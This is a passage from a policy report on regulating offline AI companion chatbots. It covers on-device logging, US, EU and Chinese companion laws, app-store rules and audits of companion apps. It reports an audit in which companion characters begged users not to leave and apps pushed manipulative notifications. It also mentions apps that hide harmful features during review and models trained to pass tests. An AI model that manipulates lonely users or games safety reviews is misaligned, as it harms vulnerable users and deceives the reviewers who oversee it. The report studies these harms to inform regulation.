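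Existing rules may be adequate when a hospital maintains the device and hospital staff must report serious failures. They are weaker for a companion used at home, where the person best able to notice a bad reply may be the one it has just harmed. At the advisory meeting, a speaker from the consultancy Healthsperien proposed a national registry to follow the long-term results of these products. Users of an offline device could take part by filling in questionnaires.

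### Storing records for later reading

Many medical devices store records for someone to read later. Some machines for sleep apnoea save each night's breathing data on a removable card, which the patient can take to a clinic. A defibrillator in a public building stores the heart trace from a rescue so that doctors can examine it afterwards. The first FreeStyle Libre glucose sensors, worn on the arm, held eight hours of readings. If the wearer waited longer than that to scan the sensor, the oldest readings were lost.

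Pacemakers have little memory, so they save a detailed trace only when the heart's rhythm looks abnormal. They record ordinary events as running totals, such as the share of heartbeats they have paced. The clinic reads both records at a check-up or receives them from a bedside unit.

A companion could use the same arrangement. It would keep daily totals, such as minutes of use and the number of times the crisis check went off. For each alarm, it would also save the time, the model version, what the app displayed, and a few messages from before and after. A small random sample of other conversations would help reviewers find crises the check missed.

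Storage would not be a serious obstacle. If a user and a companion exchange 100 pairs of messages and replies a day, at about 1.5 kilobytes per pair, a year's full text takes up roughly 55 megabytes, about a fifth of the size of one of the small models in Wei and colleagues' phone system. However, the log would have to be separate from the companion's memory so that the software did not delete it along with old notes.

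Privacy is a much bigger problem. A record of someone's breathing reveals little beyond their health and how long they sleep, but a record of their conversations could expose an affair or a plan to leave a violent partner. Even breathing data can be used against a patient's wishes. American insurers commonly check it to see whether patients use their machines enough to justify covering the machines.

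A maker could reduce this risk by encrypting the log, showing users everything in it and letting them remove passages before they hand it over. Removing passages makes the record less reliable, so the log could mark each gap without keeping the deleted words. A stricter design would save only totals and version numbers unless the user had agreed beforehand to keep text.

Somebody also has to be willing to read the log. A clinician who prescribed the companion could look at a one-page summary during an appointment, but few would have time for the transcripts. Someone who buys an ordinary companion has no clinician to show the log to, and would probably open it only after something had gone wrong. If the user had died, the family might have the phone but be unable to read the log without the passcode.

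## Companion chatbot laws applied to a device with no connection

A maker that avoids medical claims about its companion may still have to comply with newer laws written for chatbots. California, New York, China and the European Union have rules that could cover a companion that runs on the user's device. The California and New York statutes do not mention where the model runs, so courts would have to work out how to apply duties that suit a website to a phone or toy that never contacts its maker.

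| Law | In force | Who must comply | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | January 2026; annual reports from July 2027 | Anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state | An injured person can claim $1,000 per violation, or actual losses if larger |
| California SB 1119 | Most duties from July 2027 | Anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state | Up to $5,000 per affected child, or $15,000 if intentional |
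| New York's 2025 law | November 2025 | Anyone who operates or provides an AI companion | Up to $15,000 a day |
| New York S9051B | January 2027 | Anyone who provides a covered AI companion | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| EU AI Act | Manipulation ban from February 2025; disclosure from August 2026 | Mainly the company or person that markets the system under its own name | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover for manipulation; €15 million or 3% for failing to disclose |
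| China's measures | July 2026 | Providers of human-like AI services to the public in mainland China | The draft allowed warnings and suspension of the service |

### Which products the laws cover

California's SB 243 covers AI systems that converse in ordinary language, give adaptive, human-like replies and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025). The law defines companion chatbots by what they can do rather than mainly by what their makers claim, as medical-device law does. General-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini can therefore qualify as companion chatbots, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) points out.

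SB 243 exempts smart speakers, but only if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to produce emotional responses in the user. A toy like Gupta and Hsu's, which remembers a child from one day to the next, would not qualify for the exemption.

New York's 2025 law is narrower. Under the definition in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, a system is a companion only if it remembers earlier sessions, asks emotional questions unprompted and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. A local app that never asks an emotional question first would fall outside the law, even if its user confided in it every night.

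A companion chatbot on a device with no connection would still be subject to the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026. The law covers any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", with exceptions for tools such as customer-service bots that cannot discuss anything else. It lists twelve "unsafe" features, including claiming human emotions, implying a personal relationship, flattering the user and encouraging secrecy. An operator may offer these features only to users it has confirmed to be adults by an approved method, so everyone else gets the same version as children.

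One of the twelve features is using personal or health information that the user gave more than 12 hours earlier or in any previous session. Gupta and Hsu's toy builds a profile of the child and uses it in later conversations, so its maker would probably have to remove most of its memory before selling it in New York.

### How California changed its law in 2026

SB 243 originally required operators, at least every three hours, to remind users they knew were minors to take a break. SB 1119, signed on 10 September 2026, deletes that duty and the rest of SB 243's clause on minors. SB 1119 is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

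The statute's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, delays the new duties towards children until 1 July 2027 but not the deletion of the existing requirement to remind minors to take breaks. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so the state will probably have no such requirement in force for six months.

From July, the default settings for a child must turn off notifications and most memory of earlier conversations, and limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from doing any of fourteen things, such as expressing romantic interest in a child or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support.

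*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. But if an operator determines that a child is in imminent danger, the law's text lets it either alert a parent whose account is linked or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line through the device. An offline phone app can do the second if the phone can make calls.

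Changes during the bill's passage also made it easier for local companions to comply. The June version required a risk assessment using data from actual use, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The maker of an offline app would not have that data. The final version requires a summary of the operator's evaluations, with citations to public benchmarks and research. A maker could base the summary on simulated conversations like those in MIRROR-Eval.

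### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has no category for companions. It requires providers to design any AI system that talks to people so that those people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. An offline companion can meet this duty with a notice on the screen or a spoken reminder.

The Act also bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It separately bans exploiting a person's age, disability or social or economic situation. Loneliness is not on that list, so a regulator would have to fit it under one of those categories or rely on the first ban. Because likely harm is enough, a regulator could build a case by testing a copy of the companion, without any user's conversations.

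Open-source software is only partly exempt. Someone who publishes a free, open-source companion must still make it disclose that it is AI and must not make it manipulative.

The Act does not require incident reports for most local companions. It requires them only for high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, which are presumed to include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. By the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter per token, training a 3-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²³, roughly a fiftieth of that threshold.

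Some toys could be an exception, because the Act treats systems meant to recognise emotions from biometric data, such as a voice or a face, as high-risk. A toy designed to judge a child's mood from her voice would come under the reporting duty, but an app that judged it from her typed words would not. The EU has postponed most duties on high-risk systems, so the toy's maker has some time to prepare.

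### China's measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on human-like AI services in December 2025. It issued the final measures with four other agencies in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The details below come from the draft, and a maker would need to check them against the final text.

The draft covered products and services that imitate human personality and communication and interact with people emotionally. It would require much more of providers than the American laws do. A provider would have to assess users' emotions and how dependent they were, and step in if someone showed extreme emotions or signs of addiction. If a user clearly stated a plan for suicide or self-harm, a human would have to take over the conversation, and the provider would have to contact a guardian or emergency contact. A device with no connection cannot do either, but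 it could remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, which the draft also required.

The draft also required a security assessment once a service reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The maker of an offline app without accounts would have no registered users, and would need a private count of active phones to know how many monthly users it had.

### Who counts as the operator

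The answer is clearest for a *bundled model*. The app's developer makes the chatbot available, so it is the operator in California and New York, and the provider in the EU. Under SB 243, a developer could make only a weak argument that a program on someone's phone is not a "platform", which the law does not define. The app plainly lets people talk to a companion, and SB 1119 drops the word from its definition of an operator. An app store also makes the app available in the everyday sense, and neither Californian definition excludes it, but a court would probably look to the developer first because the developer decides how the app responds in a crisis.

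The company that trained the underlying model has separate duties under EU law, mostly to document the model, and these are lighter for open models. Under the European Commission's guidance, a developer who modifies a model counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, and few companion makers would come close to that.

With a *platform model*, the developer of the companion app is again the likely operator, because Apple or Google supplies only a component. SB 1119 requires a new risk assessment before an operator makes a "substantially modified" chatbot available, and any update that materially changes the chatbot's performance counts as a substantial modification. The law does not specify who has to assess the new version when Apple or Google updates the underlying model, or how the app's developer could do so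 beforehand.

The manufacturer is the obvious operator of *companion hardware*. A shop that sells the toy may also make it available, which could matter when the manufacturer is abroad or has gone out of business. S9051B lets New York's attorney general sue companies outside the state, but collecting a penalty from an overseas toy maker would be harder.

A *self-assembled companion* may have no operator, because each supplier provides only a part of it. The model's publisher supplied only the weights, the program that runs the model has a chat window but no companion, and the character card is only text. New York's laws also exclude operators from their definitions of a user, so a person who assembles their own companion either has no operator or is the operator and therefore not a protected user. The EU's duties on people who use AI systems do not apply to purely personal use.

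*New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) interprets S9051B in much the same way. According to the blog, which covers AI on home computers, the law does not expressly ban owning model weights or running them privately, but offering a self-hosted companion to the public may make someone an operator. No court has ruled on this, and a blog post is weak authority for anyone deciding whether to comply.

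The legal position changes once someone shares what they have built. A hobbyist who publishes a free download combining a model, a program and a character makes a companion available, and California's definitions do not require a sale. Read literally, they also cover a father who sets up a companion on his daughter's laptop. He would have to document a risk assessment and publish a child safety policy on his website. SB 1119 contains no exception for families, though a prosecutor is unlikely to pursue him.

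### Which duties still work offline

The table sorts the main duties by what a maker needs in order to carry them out.

| Duty | Source | With no connection |
|---|---|---|
| **The maker can build it in** | | |
| Tell users that they are talking to AI | California, New York, EU, China | Works |
| Remind users to take a break or that the companion is AI | California (children), New York, China | Works, using the device's clock |
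| Show a helpline after signs of suicidal thoughts | California, New York | Works as well as the crisis check does |
| Keep the companion from manipulating users or harming children | California, New York, EU | Works as well as the maker's training and tests do |
| Limit a child to two hours a day | California | Works on one device, but cannot add up time across several |
| Assess risks before release | California | Works |
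| **It needs to know the user's age** | | |
| Give children a restricted version | California, New York, China | Works if the operating system supplies an age signal or everyone gets the restricted version |
| **It needs data from the device, or a report from a person** | | |
| Count crisis referrals each year | California | Fails unless devices report |
| Alert a parent | California, as one of two options | Fails, but a direct link to a crisis line is enough |
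| Keep conversations that show serious self-harm by a child | California | Works only if someone gives the maker a copy |
| Monitor users for dependence | China (draft) | The device can check, but the maker cannot follow up |
| Report serious incidents | EU, for high-risk systems | Depends on complaints |

New York's 2025 law suits a local companion surprisingly well. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, as published by Public.Law, requires the companion itself to contain a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to help, which a phone can hold. According to EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, the law also requires a notice that the user is not talking to a human, at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. It does not require operators to report anything, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark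 AI Companion Laws*.

A maker can avoid finding out users' ages by giving everyone the child's version. SB 1119 expressly allows this, though the maker could not relax the limits for anyone it did not know to be an adult. An adult who uses a companion for three hours on bad nights would lose access after one hour. From January 2027, another Californian law, AB 1043, will require device makers and app stores to supply apps with the user's age range, but a toy without an app store would not receive this information.

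An officer can check the built-in duties by buying the product and talking to it. The remaining duties are harder to enforce. Under SB 1119, an operator that knows a child has seriously self-harmed because of its chatbot must keep any record of the relevant conversations for at least three years. The maker of an offline app may learn of the case from a parent, but the only record is on the child's phone, where the companion's memory software may be about to delete it. The maker could tell the family how to export the conversation and design the app to keep records of any crisis for three years.

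Some penalties also depend on the company controlling a server. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the remedies under S9051B include shutting down the chatbot and destroying data. A court could stop a company from selling an offline companion or order it to release an update, but existing copies would keep working until users installed the update.

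### A first annual report from an offline app

From July 2027, SB 243 requires each operator to report once a year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report must state how many times the operator referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year and describe how the operator detects and responds to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data.

Suppose a two-person company sells an offline companion app that 5,000 Californians used throughout 2026. The company can easily write the descriptions for its first report, which covers 2026, but it has no data for the count because users' phones have sent it nothing. If the app kept a tally on each phone, the company could release an update that asks users to send their totals. If it didn't, nobody can recover the number.

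If crises are as common and the app's check is as accurate as in the earlier example on false alarms (the check wrongly flags 1% of users who are not in crisis), the app will flag about 57 users a week. At one notice per flag, that is roughly 2,950 notices a year, about 350 of them to users in crisis.

The company could collect this total without seeing any one phone's count. Each phone would cap its yearly count at 20, to limit any single user's effect on the total, and send it through secure aggregation. Noise at ε = 1 would then have a standard deviation of 20 × √2, or about 28 notices, about 1% of the total.

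Phones that send no total would cause a much larger error. If only 40% of users agreed to send their phone's total, the company would count about 1,180 notices. It could report that number, which is too low, or multiply it by 2.5, which assumes that users who refused had crises at the same rate as users who agreed. SB 243 does not specify whether an estimate is acceptable, or how to treat notices shown to people outside California.

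The published number would also be hard to interpret. A competitor with identical users and a check that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of people would report about 610 notices. A reader might conclude that the competitor's users were much less troubled, when only the accuracy of the check differed. SB 243 limits the report to the count and the descriptions of the protocols, so the number of users and the error rate have no obvious place in it, though the company could include both in its description of how it detects suicidal thoughts.

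The law also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts. It does not define the phrase, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). A small developer could reasonably cite published tests of its detector, if it ran them on the compressed model it ships.

It would be risky for the company to report zero on the theory that the phones issued the notices, because it relies on the same notices to show that it has the crisis protocol SB 243 requires. If it filed no report, it might not face much of a penalty. SB 243 lets people sue if a violation injures them, and a missing report would rarely injure anyone. State prosecutors could try using California's general law against unlawful business practices instead.

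The honest course would be to report the total from the phones that responded, explain in the protocol description how the company obtained it, and ask the office beforehand whether it will accept that.

### Reaching models through download sites

Another Californian law, AB 853, addresses models that have no operator by regulating the websites that host them. According to the law firm O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025), from January 2027 a site that offers AI models or their source code for download must not knowingly offer a system that does not include the disclosures required by the state's AI Transparency Act. These include hidden marks identifying content as AI-generated. The penalty is $5,000 per violation.

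The Transparency Act's marks are for images, video and audio, so they cover little of what a companion does. A companion's synthetic voice might need a mark, but its typed replies would not. AB 853 is more useful as a precedent, because it gives the state a company to regulate even when the model's creator is anonymous and its users run it at home.

A legislature could adapt the idea by requiring large download sites to show crisis-test results for any model whose page promotes it as a companion. People would see the results before choosing a model, and the site would not need to see any conversations. But most people build companions from general models, which the rule would not cover, and the character card may come from somewhere else, so a test of the model alone would miss the card's effect. Users could also download from a site abroad or alter the model afterwards, and the law would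 not affect copies they already had.

Governor Newsom signed AB 853, but O'Melveny reports that he cited concerns about how sites would implement it and encouraged legislators to pass a follow-up bill in 2026. A large site can host files from many thousands of people, and checking each file for safety in a crisis would be much harder than checking it for a hidden mark.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, may reach further. It stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A person who altered a model to remove its refusals and gave it to others could not use that defence. The injured person would still have to prove that the alteration caused the harm.

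### Extending the laws to local companions

The best argument for covering local companions is that a harmful reply does the same damage wherever the model runs. If the laws applied only to cloud services, a company could escape them by moving its model onto the phone, and children could end up with the least supervised products. Most of the duties in the table also reduce privacy very little, because the device can carry them out on its own.

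Local companions may solve a problem that these laws create for cloud services. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that duties to detect a crisis push operators to analyse conversations and keep sensitive records about users' mental health. A phone can run the check and show the helpline without sending the result anywhere. The privacy conflict returns only when the law requires an annual count or an alert to a parent. Because the count mainly reflects how sensitive the detector is, it seems a poor reason to make a private app send data, especially if people with good reasons for secrecy would then stop using the app.

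Free speech is a harder objection. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the US Constitution protects computer source code as speech. Courts have not settled whether that protection covers model weights, which people do not read as text. S9051B also restricts the content of a chatbot's replies, including opinions and flattery. Popular AI found no clear answer in the bill's text on whether it would prohibit a reply as mild as praising a smart question. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that the Business Council of New York State called the bill unworkable and an effective ban on minors using essential tools. Common Sense Media, which backed the bill, called it a model for other states.

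A state has a strong interest in what a company sells to children. Its interest is much weaker when an adult writes a character card for their own use, which is closer to writing fiction. Enforcing rules against that person would also require someone to inspect their computer.

Another objection to the laws is their cost. SB 1119 exempts companies with under $500 million in yearly revenue from independent audits until 2032, but not from the risk assessment or from testing the app's safety features every two years on a representative sample of children and parents. According to the Assembly committee, the American Innovators Network, which lobbied against the bill, argued that it would impose disproportionate costs on startups. A large company can spread these costs over millions of users, but a volunteer who gives an app away has no revenue to pay for them and may stop publishing it. People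 who wanted a local companion might then assemble their own without any crisis check.

The law could therefore sensibly apply only to those who distribute a finished companion to the public, even for free. It could require them to include a disclosure, a crisis check and a working address for complaints. The more expensive duties could start above a certain number of downloads, which the developer can count without any data from users' devices. For the annual report, legislators could let the maker of an offline companion submit the crisis check's test results and settings instead of a count. Regulators could repeat the test on their own copy of the app.

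## App-store rules and audits of their enforcement

Apple and Google hold copies of most phone apps, so their staff can test a companion app without seeing any user's conversation. The companies can also set conditions for selling the app and later remove it from their stores.

Like other tests, store review works better for a model bundled with the app than for a cloud model, because people use the version the reviewers tried until the maker submits an update. This advantage is weaker if the app downloads its model separately, and it disappears if the app uses a platform model.

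### What a store can do about copies already installed

Most of a store's powers affect new users more than existing ones.

| Power | New users | Copies already installed |
|---|---|---|
| Review before sale | Can keep the app out of the store | No effect |
| Age rating | Can stop children from downloading the app | Parental controls can hide an app with too high a rating |
| Required reporting button | Comes with the app | Appears only after an update |
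| Age signal | Lets the app give children a restricted version | Works only if the installed version asks for it |
| Demand for an update | Get the corrected version | Keep the fault until they update |
| Removal from the store | Cannot download the app | Keep working, but usually get no more updates |
| Revoked certificate | Cannot install the app normally | May stop opening once the device goes online |

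Removing an offline companion app from a store because it handles crises badly can leave existing users worse off, since they keep the faulty version and the maker loses its main way of sending them a fix. A store would do better to stop new downloads while still letting the maker update existing copies.

Revoking a developer's certificate, the digital credential used to sign software, is more drastic. Apple's developer contract lets it revoke a certificate at its sole discretion, and a Mac program may then stop running. In January 2019 Apple revoked a certificate that Facebook had misused to give the public a data-collecting app, and Facebook's internal iPhone apps stopped working. Google has gone further and remotely deleted apps from people's Android phones, as it did with two in 2010. Both companies have used these powers mainly against malicious software and rule-breaking developers.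 Using them on an AI companion would cut off everyone who relies on it, including people it had never harmed.

The same contract lets Apple notify users of signed software when it believes their safety requires it. This could be very useful for an offline companion, whose maker may have no list of users to warn. But neither a warning nor a revocation can reach a device that never goes online.

Most toys do not pass through an app store, though some need a phone app for setup. A developer must tell Apple if an app connects to a physical device, and Apple can ask for a sample at the developer's expense. Apple's reviewers could therefore test the toy itself.

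### Rules on content, health claims and hidden changes

Google has the more explicit rule on chatbots. Since early 2024, Google Play's policy on AI-generated content has covered apps in which talking to a chatbot is a central feature. Users must be able to report offensive output without leaving the app, and developers are supposed to use those reports to improve their filters. The policy also bans generative AI apps intended mainly for sexual gratification.

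An offline companion app can comply with app-store reporting rules without monitoring its users. It can let them choose which messages to report, then send those messages once the phone is online. However, users who find a harmful reply comforting are unlikely to report it.

Apple's nearest equivalent is a rule on user-generated content. The April 2026 version of its *App Review Guidelines* requires apps with such content to filter objectionable material, accept reports, block abusive users and publish contact details. The rule clearly applies to companion apps where people share characters, but less clearly to a companion's private replies, which no user wrote or posted. Apple revised the rule in autumn 2026 to cover intimate images made with AI without the subject's consent.

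Apple may look more closely at apps that could give inaccurate medical information or that people could use for diagnosis or treatment. It says these apps should remind users to check with a doctor before making medical decisions. Because Apple's wording covers possible uses, it may apply to a companion app that makes no medical claims and is not legally a medical device. Google requires developers to declare their apps' health features and bans features that are misleading or potentially harmful.

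Apple also prohibits apps from changing their behaviour after approval. In autumn 2026 it gave this rule its own guideline, partly in response to apps that hide harmful features during review, according to its developer news page *Siri AI is now open to all developers*. A companion's maker could change the app's behaviour substantially by replacing its model file. Apple's contract restricts downloads of executable code but lets apps download extra assets, and a model's weights are data, not code. The maker would still have to submit the change for review. A store could check by recording a digital fingerprint of the approved file and comparing it with the fingerprint of the file users later receive.

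Some privacy rules favour local companions. Digital Watch's *New guidelines by Apple curb how apps send user data* reports that Apple requires apps to tell users before sharing their personal data with another company's AI. A companion that keeps all data on the phone has nothing to disclose under this rule.

Other privacy rules could hinder safety monitoring. Apps in Apple's Kids Category may not send device information to third parties, which could rule out a version of secure aggregation that relies on an outside organisation. Apple also forbids apps that use its nudity detector from sending any information off the device about whether the detector flagged an image. A companion could therefore warn a child about a photo, but its maker could not count the warnings, even with differential privacy.

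### Apple's terms for its platform model

Apple's contract requires developers who build on its platform model to follow a separate list of acceptable uses and "maintain reasonable guardrails" to support it. The uses prohibited in the 2025 list included pornographic material and regulated healthcare services. Apple can update the list at any time, and the contract does not define "reasonable". Apple's own guardrails already flag self-harm, according to NatashaTheRobot's *Introduction to Apple's FoundationModels*, but the contract makes developers responsible for guardrails too. It would therefore be safer for a developer to add a crisis check and keep records of the tests than to rely on Apple's guardrails alone.

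Apple gathered its AI terms into a new subsection in 2026, according to AppleMagazine, but the duty is older. Apple (2025) already referred to the acceptable-use list, and an earlier wording in Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples* contains the same guardrails requirement. That wording also required developers to keep their add-ons compatible with the current model. The August 2026 clause omits this requirement, although an outdated add-on still won't work with a new model.

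Apple cannot see a companion's conversations when the model runs on the phone, so it would probably learn of a breach from its own tests, a complaint or the press. It could then remove the app. Apple's terms for users also let it disable any of its AI features without notice, but doing so would affect harmless companions built on the same model.

Apple's contract with developers also creates a problem for medical companions, because developers agree not to seek regulatory permission that might cause an Apple product to be regulated. If the FDA wanted to assess Apple's model as part of a treatment for depression, the app's maker could breach the contract by applying for permission. This is another reason for a medical app to include its own model.

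### Age ratings and age signals

Developers largely determine their own age ratings by answering a questionnaire. From 16 November 2026, Apple asks in its questionnaire whether an app includes a virtual companion that engages users in romantic or sexual content. Apps with such a companion get a minimum rating of 18+, and every developer must answer the question by 12 January 2027, according to Apple.

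A companion that offers only friendship does not fit this description, even if a lonely teenager becomes dependent on it. A companion that lets users write their own characters is harder to classify because it may turn romantic at a user's request, so its maker should test for this before answering no.

A rating applies to the whole app, whereas an age signal lets one app treat children and adults differently. Apple's tool gives an app an age range, such as 13 to 15, rather than a date of birth. The user or a parent declares the age, and Apple may confirm it with a payment card or identity document. Families can choose whether to share the range, except where a law requires sharing. An app can use the range on the phone without a server of its own.

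Utah, Texas and Louisiana passed laws in 2025 that require app stores to establish users' ages, obtain a parent's consent before a child downloads an app, and pass age information to developers. The main duties were due to start in May 2026 in Utah and July 2026 in Louisiana. A federal judge blocked the Texas law in December 2025, shortly before it was due to take effect, and the state appealed. Later rulings or amendments may have changed these dates.

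Under California's AB 1043, the person who sets up a device enters the user's age, and the operating system sends apps one of four age brackets (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or adult). The law does not require parental consent or proof of age. As signed, it takes effect in January 2027, with a July deadline for devices already in use. It covers computers as well as phones, so the age signal could reach desktop companions that no app store has reviewed.

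Under AB 1043, a developer that receives the age signal is treated as knowing the user's age range. With an offline app, the signal may never leave the phone, so the developer could claim not to have received it. A court might respond that the app received it on the developer's behalf. A cautious developer would program the app to switch to the child's version whenever the signal indicates a child.

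The judge in the Texas case compared the law to making bookshops check every customer's age at the door. California's approach is less intrusive but easier to evade, since a child can enter a false age or borrow a parent's phone.

### Outside audits

Apple reports that in 2025 it blocked more than 150,000 apps with safety issues and closed over 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse. Those figures do not measure how many bad apps got through, so outsiders have to find that out themselves.

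In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, searched Google Play and Apple's App Store for apps that undress people in photos and tested them on pictures of AI-generated women. It found 55 in Google Play and 47 in the App Store, although both companies ban such material. Apple said it had removed 28 of them, and Google suspended several. Testers can identify an app like this with one picture, but they would need much longer to show that an AI companion was making someone dependent.

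In December 2024 two child-safety groups, the Heat Initiative and ParentsTogether Action, checked Apple's age ratings. A researcher spent 24 hours looking at about 800 apps and judged more than 200 of them, roughly a quarter, unsuitable for the ages in their ratings. That share is probably too high for the whole store, because the groups campaign for stricter rules and were looking for risky kinds of app.

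Even an accurate age rating may not keep a child from downloading an app. In 2021, the Tech Transparency Project tested Apple's store with an account for an invented 14-year-old and got past a prompt to confirm that the user was at least 17 by tapping "OK". Apple's contract now allows the company to limit minors' downloads based on how it classifies an app.

Audits of privacy claims matter particularly for local companions, because their main selling point is often that they send no data off the device. In 2023 Mozilla compared the privacy labels of 40 popular Google Play apps with the apps' privacy policies and found discrepancies for nearly 80% of the apps. A tester can check a local companion more directly by talking to it and recording what the phone transmits.

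### A study of five companion apps

*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed audit of companion apps. The team listed more than 130 apps and chose the five with the most users among those that focus on simulated relationships and let people customise a character. One researcher followed a script on each app, first creating an account and a character, then exploring the free features, and finally paying for a subscription. The researcher also returned after 4 and 25 hours to see what each app did to win the user back.

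Two team members then separately reviewed each app's second- and third-stage recordings and compared notes. The team made 575 annotations. The table shows the main categories it counted for each app.

| App | Unclear or misleading information | Manipulative choices | Human-like presentation | Stereotypes and erotica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 19 | 3 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 18 | 33 |
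| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 25 | 4 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 58 | 13 |
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 51 | 2 |

Some of the manipulation used ordinary sales tactics, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X". Other examples exploited the user's relationship with the character. When the researcher said they planned to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's character begged them to stay. Replika has a "diary" describing what the character did while the user was away. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and stopping them required changing at least four settings.

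These counts do not measure how harmful each app is. Annotators can find more in an app with more screens, and a small "X" counts as much as a plea not to leave. The researchers used each app only briefly, mostly as a new customer registered as male, so they could not observe how a relationship developed over months. They also did not check the apps against store rules. Some of Linky's content seems hard to reconcile with Google's policy on sexual material, but the study cannot show how often Google fails to enforce that policy.

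The walk-through method would work well on a local companion, because the researchers needed only a phone and a copy of the app. An offline companion can't send messages from a server, but it can still schedule notifications, keep a diary and display messages begging users to stay. Rauh and colleagues recommend that app stores have ways to assure consumers' safety, and a walk-through like theirs could be one of them.

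### User reviews as a warning signal

Users can review an offline companion app in the store even if the app sends no data. Google shows developers which version of the app a reviewer had, which helps them reproduce a fault.

Rauh and colleagues collected 13,984 Google Play reviews of the same five apps, written between April 2025 and April 2026. For each behaviour, they wrote a short example review describing it, used software to find the 20 most similar real reviews, and counted how many of those described the behaviour. The differences between apps were broadly similar to those in the walk-throughs. Users complained, for instance, that features they had paid for did not work.

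This method can confirm that users notice a problem, but not how common it is. Finding 10 relevant reviews among the 20 most similar does not mean that half of all users were affected. The researchers also excluded very short reviews and those not in English. Some apps reward users for promoting them, which could inflate their ratings.

Reviews are even less useful for detecting rare and serious harm. Suppose an offline companion has 5,000 users and mishandles a crisis for 0.015% of them each week, the rate in an earlier example. That comes to about 39 mishandled crises a year. If 1% of those users reviewed the app and described the incident, there would be about a one-in-three chance of at least one such review in a year. People in crisis may be less likely than others to write a review, and someone who depends on a companion may give it five stars.

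Stores can also give makers a count of active users, which they need to interpret a rise in complaints. Apple gives developers estimates of how many devices actively use an app, based on users who agree to share analytics, so the app doesn't need its own telemetry to count them.

### What reviewers can test

Apple has said that more than 500 experts review about 100,000 apps a week. If each works 40 hours, that leaves about 12 minutes per app. A 20-turn conversation with a model running on a phone can take about 7 minutes, at ten tokens a second and 200 tokens a reply. A reviewer would have time to simulate only one crisis, so a companion app that mishandles one crisis in ten would have a 90% chance of passing.

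Software could do much better. Singapore's MIRROR-Eval test used 120 conversations for each product. At the same speed, that many would take about 13 hours on one phone, or just over an hour on twelve phones. Apple or Google could easily afford to run such a test on apps that present themselves as companions, and to repeat it whenever the model changed.

Even then, the store would be testing invented conversations rather than users' real ones, and would depend on users to report problems that nobody had thought to simulate.

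### Programs that bypass the stores

People can install desktop programs such as Ollama and LM Studio directly from their makers' websites. Apple scans many Mac programs distributed this way for malicious code and security flaws, but not for bad advice. Apple could revoke a program's certificate, but that would also affect people who use the program for coding. The model and the character card are separate files, and other programs could still use them.

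Apple's model may also become available to desktop companion apps. In *Is programmatic use of fm serve from a distributed macOS app permitted?*, a developer asked on Apple's forum whether a Mac program is allowed to use a new local connection to the model. Apple's contract forbids automated access "except as expressly permitted", so the answer depends on whether Apple offering the connection counts as express permission.

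In the EU and Japan, developers can now distribute iPhone apps outside Apple's store, although Apple still checks them against some of its rules. In the April 2026 guidelines, these included the rules on medical apps, hidden features, honest age ratings and contact details, but not the general requirement for a way to report offensive user content. Android users can also install apps from outside Google's store. In 2025 Google announced plans to require most developers of such apps to verify their identities, starting in four countries in September 2026. This would give Google someone to contact about a dangerous companion app, but verification would not include testing the app.

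An app store could still protect many people who would never assemble an AI companion themselves, including most young children. But as with the chatbot laws, burdensome requirements might lead some adults to use unreviewed programs.

### Giving two companies the decisive power

Relying on app stores would let Apple and Google decide which companions most people could have. Both companies make their own AI assistants, so they might treat competitors more harshly. Governments can also pressure them. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration officers, after the Justice Department asked it to. A government could similarly demand the removal of a companion that discussed abortion or sexuality.

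Apple and Google can already remove apps from their stores, and they would keep that power even if they didn't use it for safety, so it is better to limit how they use it. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to explain removals to the developers affected. For companion apps, a store could publish its test of how apps respond to users in crisis, let an independent laboratory run it, and give developers the failed conversations and time to fix the fault. The store would need to keep some test conversations secret so that developers could not train their models just to pass the test.

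## Incident reports, court cases and clinical case reports

When tests have missed harms from companion chatbots, the people who noticed them afterwards have mostly been relatives, journalists, doctors and lawyers.

### How cases have come to light

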